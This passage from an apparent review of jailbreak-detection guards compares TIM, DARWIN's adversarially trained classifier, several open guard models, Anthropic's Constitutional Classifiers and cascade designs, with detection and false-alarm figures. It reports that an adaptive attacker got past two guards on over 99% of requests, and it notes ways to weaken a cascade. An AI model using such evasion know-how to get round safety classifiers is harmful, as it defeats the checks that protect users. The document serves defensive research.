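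The test is fairly easy because the attacks share a conspicuous format that the ordinary prompts don't have. A model that refused everything in this format would get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues also identified refusals by their opening phrases. In another test, they mixed two attacks on models that read images, and TIM still reduced the success rate to a very low level.

TIM cut the average time per prompt from 7.18 to 5.49 seconds, including 0.67 seconds for training, because refusals are shorter than harmful answers. But half of the prompts were attacks, and the saving would mostly disappear if attacks were rare. The detector itself adds only 0.4% to the running time.

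TIM requires an operator who can change the target model's weights while people are using it. A false detection could teach the model to refuse a harmless kind of request, and deleting the stored example wouldn't undo the training.

### DARWIN's moving target

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) trains a classifier against an automated attacker that keeps improving. In each round, the attacker looks for disguises that fool the current guard, and the guard then trains on them. Only the attacker has a memory, a growing collection of methods that have worked. The guard is a single classifier based on the open model Qwen3Guard.

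The guard trains on each prompt in two forms. With $x$ for the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ for the disguised version, $y$ for the correct label, $G$ for the guard and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong verdict, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G(\tilde{x}),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(G(x),y)\big]$$

The first term trains the guard to classify disguised prompts correctly, and the second keeps it accurate on plain prompts. Qi and colleagues disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so a disguise alone doesn't indicate whether a prompt is harmful. For instance, the training data would also include harmless requests in the film-set wrapper.

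They compared several training methods with the same budget and the same number of examples. The table gives the average detection rate on nine collections of harmful prompts:

| Training method | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| One fixed data set from the strongest attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks during training, attacker fixed at 100 methods | 90.3% |
| New attacks during training, attacker fixed at 200 methods | 92.5% |
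| Improving attacker that doesn't adapt to the guard | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

Training on the fixed data set gave the worst result, even though the data came from the most advanced attacker. The benefit therefore comes partly from having the newest attacks and partly from choosing examples that the current guard gets wrong. A memory that stores only failures also selects such examples.

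On attack families left out of training, the success rate fell from 54% against an early version of DARWIN's guard to 26% against the final one. The success rate was 49% with an attacker limited to its first 50 methods. The guard's training partly carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

Training on disguised harmless prompts greatly reduced false alarms. The full guard passed 98.8% of the questions in PIQA, a set about everyday physical tasks, and 80.0% of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones. These rates fell to 81.5% and 59.0% without disguised harmless prompts in training, and to 58.2% and 25.0% without any harmless prompts. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers might also have raised fewer false alarms with a different selection of harmless examples.

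### What current classifiers achieve

Qi and colleagues also tested six open guard models on the same nine collections. The table lists one collection, JailbreakHub, separately because it consists of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online.

| Guard | Average detection rate, nine collections | Detection rate, JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 54.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.5% | 31.2% |
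| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| Nemotron Guard | 81.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 80.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| DARWIN's guard | 95.0% | 95.2% |

The developers of the winning guard ran this test, so its lead may be somewhat overstated. But the differences among the other guards are large too. Llama Guard 3, which Membrane and SafeHarbor were tested against, catches less than a third of the JailbreakHub prompts, while four other guards catch about three quarters or more. Beating Llama Guard 3 is therefore weak evidence that a memory-based guard would beat a good current classifier.

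DARWIN's guard raised false alarms on 2.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 20% of JailbreakBench's. For YuFeng-XGuard, the rates were 6% and 41%.

Qi and colleagues also tested two of these guards against an attacker who adapts, and both did much worse. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the prompts in the fixed HarmBench test. When DARWIN's attacker had up to 60 tries per request, it got past Qwen3Guard on 99.7% of HarmBench requests, with an average of 2.7 tries. Against YuFeng-XGuard, it succeeded on 99.2% with an average of 3.7. None of the memory guards has been tested against this attacker, so it isn't known whether they would do better.

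Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for classifiers with a narrower task. It describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Developers can cover a new threat by changing the list and generating new examples.

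People hired to attack an early version spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version reduced the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It also uses small classifiers that take the target model's internal activity as input, which adds little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. According to Anthropic, the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs about a fortieth of the computation of a version that runs the large classifier on everything. It again showed strong protection against universal jailbreaks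 in over 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the false-alarm rates in most tests of memory guards, but the rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's classifiers target a few severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, and most ordinary conversations are unrelated to them. Membrane and Llama Guard 3 screen many more kinds of request, and their test sets contain harmless prompts written to look suspicious. The figures do show that single-purpose classifiers can run on real traffic with very few refusals.

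### The designs side by side

The table combines results from different tests, so small differences between columns mean little. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed so far measured that point.

| | Fixed classifier | Classifier retrained on recorded attacks | Similarity lookup | Memory read by a language model | Several agents without a memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Untested separately from new attacks | Peng and colleagues: success rate cut more than 240-fold | Galinkin and Sablotny: 88% caught | Choi and colleagues: 78–100% caught | Zeng and colleagues: 8% still succeed |
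| New attacks | Qi and colleagues: 31–81% of JailbreakHub caught | Choi and colleagues: 99% caught | Gakh: 81–84% caught in a disguise missing from the store | Choi and colleagues: 77% caught before learning, 87% after | Wit and Pang: 35–73% of harmful answers caught |
| False alarms | Choi and colleagues: 3% on HarmBench with Llama Guard 3 | Choi and colleagues: 18–20% on HarmBench | Galinkin and Sablotny: 3% | Choi and colleagues: 4–5% on HarmBench while learning | Zeng and colleagues: 7% |
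| Delay per prompt | Leng and colleagues: 0.75 seconds with the first Llama Guard | Untested, but probably the same as before retraining | Untested | Choi and colleagues: 2.3 or 12.9 seconds | Zeng and colleagues: 7 seconds |
| Update | Inan and colleagues: new categories in the prompt | Choi and colleagues: training, tests and a new release | Gakh: a new entry, then a check of the threshold | Choi and colleagues: a new entry between prompts | Cai and colleagues: new instructions from labelled examples |
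| Access to the target model | Inan and colleagues: prompt or answer | Choi and colleagues: prompt | Galinkin and Sablotny: prompt | Choi and colleagues: prompt | Zeng and colleagues: answer |
| Inspection | Inan and colleagues: category of the violation | Choi and colleagues: change hidden in the weights | Vigil: closest stored prompts | Choi and colleagues: readable entries that the operator can delete | Zeng and colleagues: the agents' written analyses |

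Some systems need more access than their column suggests. MAAG needs a model with readable hidden states, though not necessarily the target model, and TIM needs the target model's weights. Some classifiers, such as Constitutional Classifiers++, also read internal activity, so a classifier doesn't always need less access than a memory-based system.

On HarmBench, Membrane runs more than five times as fast without its critic, and its average F1 falls only slightly, from 93.4% to 91.7%. With the critic, the guard makes two model calls per prompt and processes about 6,400 tokens, mostly from retrieved entries. Without it, the guard makes one call and processes 2,300 tokens.

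### Cascades

An operator can combine a classifier with a slower guard. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every prompt and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower check. If the first check takes $t_1$ seconds, the second takes $t_2$, and the classifier passes on a share $e$ of all prompts, the average time per prompt is

$$t = t_1 + e\,t_2$$

Leng and colleagues give a cost of 0.75 for Llama Guard and 2.94 for MAAG, and their throughput figures imply that these are seconds per prompt. Suppose that a cascade uses these two guards, that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and that the classifier passes on 99% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts. The second guard then blocks 90% of the attacks it receives and 10% of the harmless prompts. With these invented rates, a million prompts give:

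| | Prompts | Passed to the second guard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 990 | 891 |
| Harmless prompts | 999,000 | 49,950 | 4,995 |

Only 5.1% of the traffic reaches the second guard, so the average time per prompt is $0.75+0.051\times2.94\approx0.90$ seconds, less than a third of the time if MAAG checked every prompt. The cascade catches 89% of the attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Elsewhere in their paper, Leng and colleagues say that MAAG adds about 10 seconds per query. With that delay, the average would still be only 1.26 seconds, but a prompt that reached the second guard would take nearly 11.

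A cascade saves time as long as $e$ stays below $1-t_1/t_2$, or about 74% using the shorter MAAG time. Ordinary traffic should stay well below that, but someone could slow the system by flooding it with doubtful prompts.

If the classifier forwards only 40% of prompts that use a new wrapper, the cascade will catch at most 40% of them, even if the memory contains a perfect rule for that wrapper. A fixed classifier in front of a memory can therefore cancel the memory's main advantage.

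To avoid this, an operator could run a similarity lookup next to the classifier and pass any prompt that either flags to the second guard. The lookup needs an embedding but no call to a large language model, so it should take little enough compute to run on every prompt. A new attack would go into the lookup's store the day someone found it, and the second guard could dismiss many of the lookup's false matches. The operator could then add the recorded attack, with variants and similar harmless prompts, to the training data for the classifier's next release.
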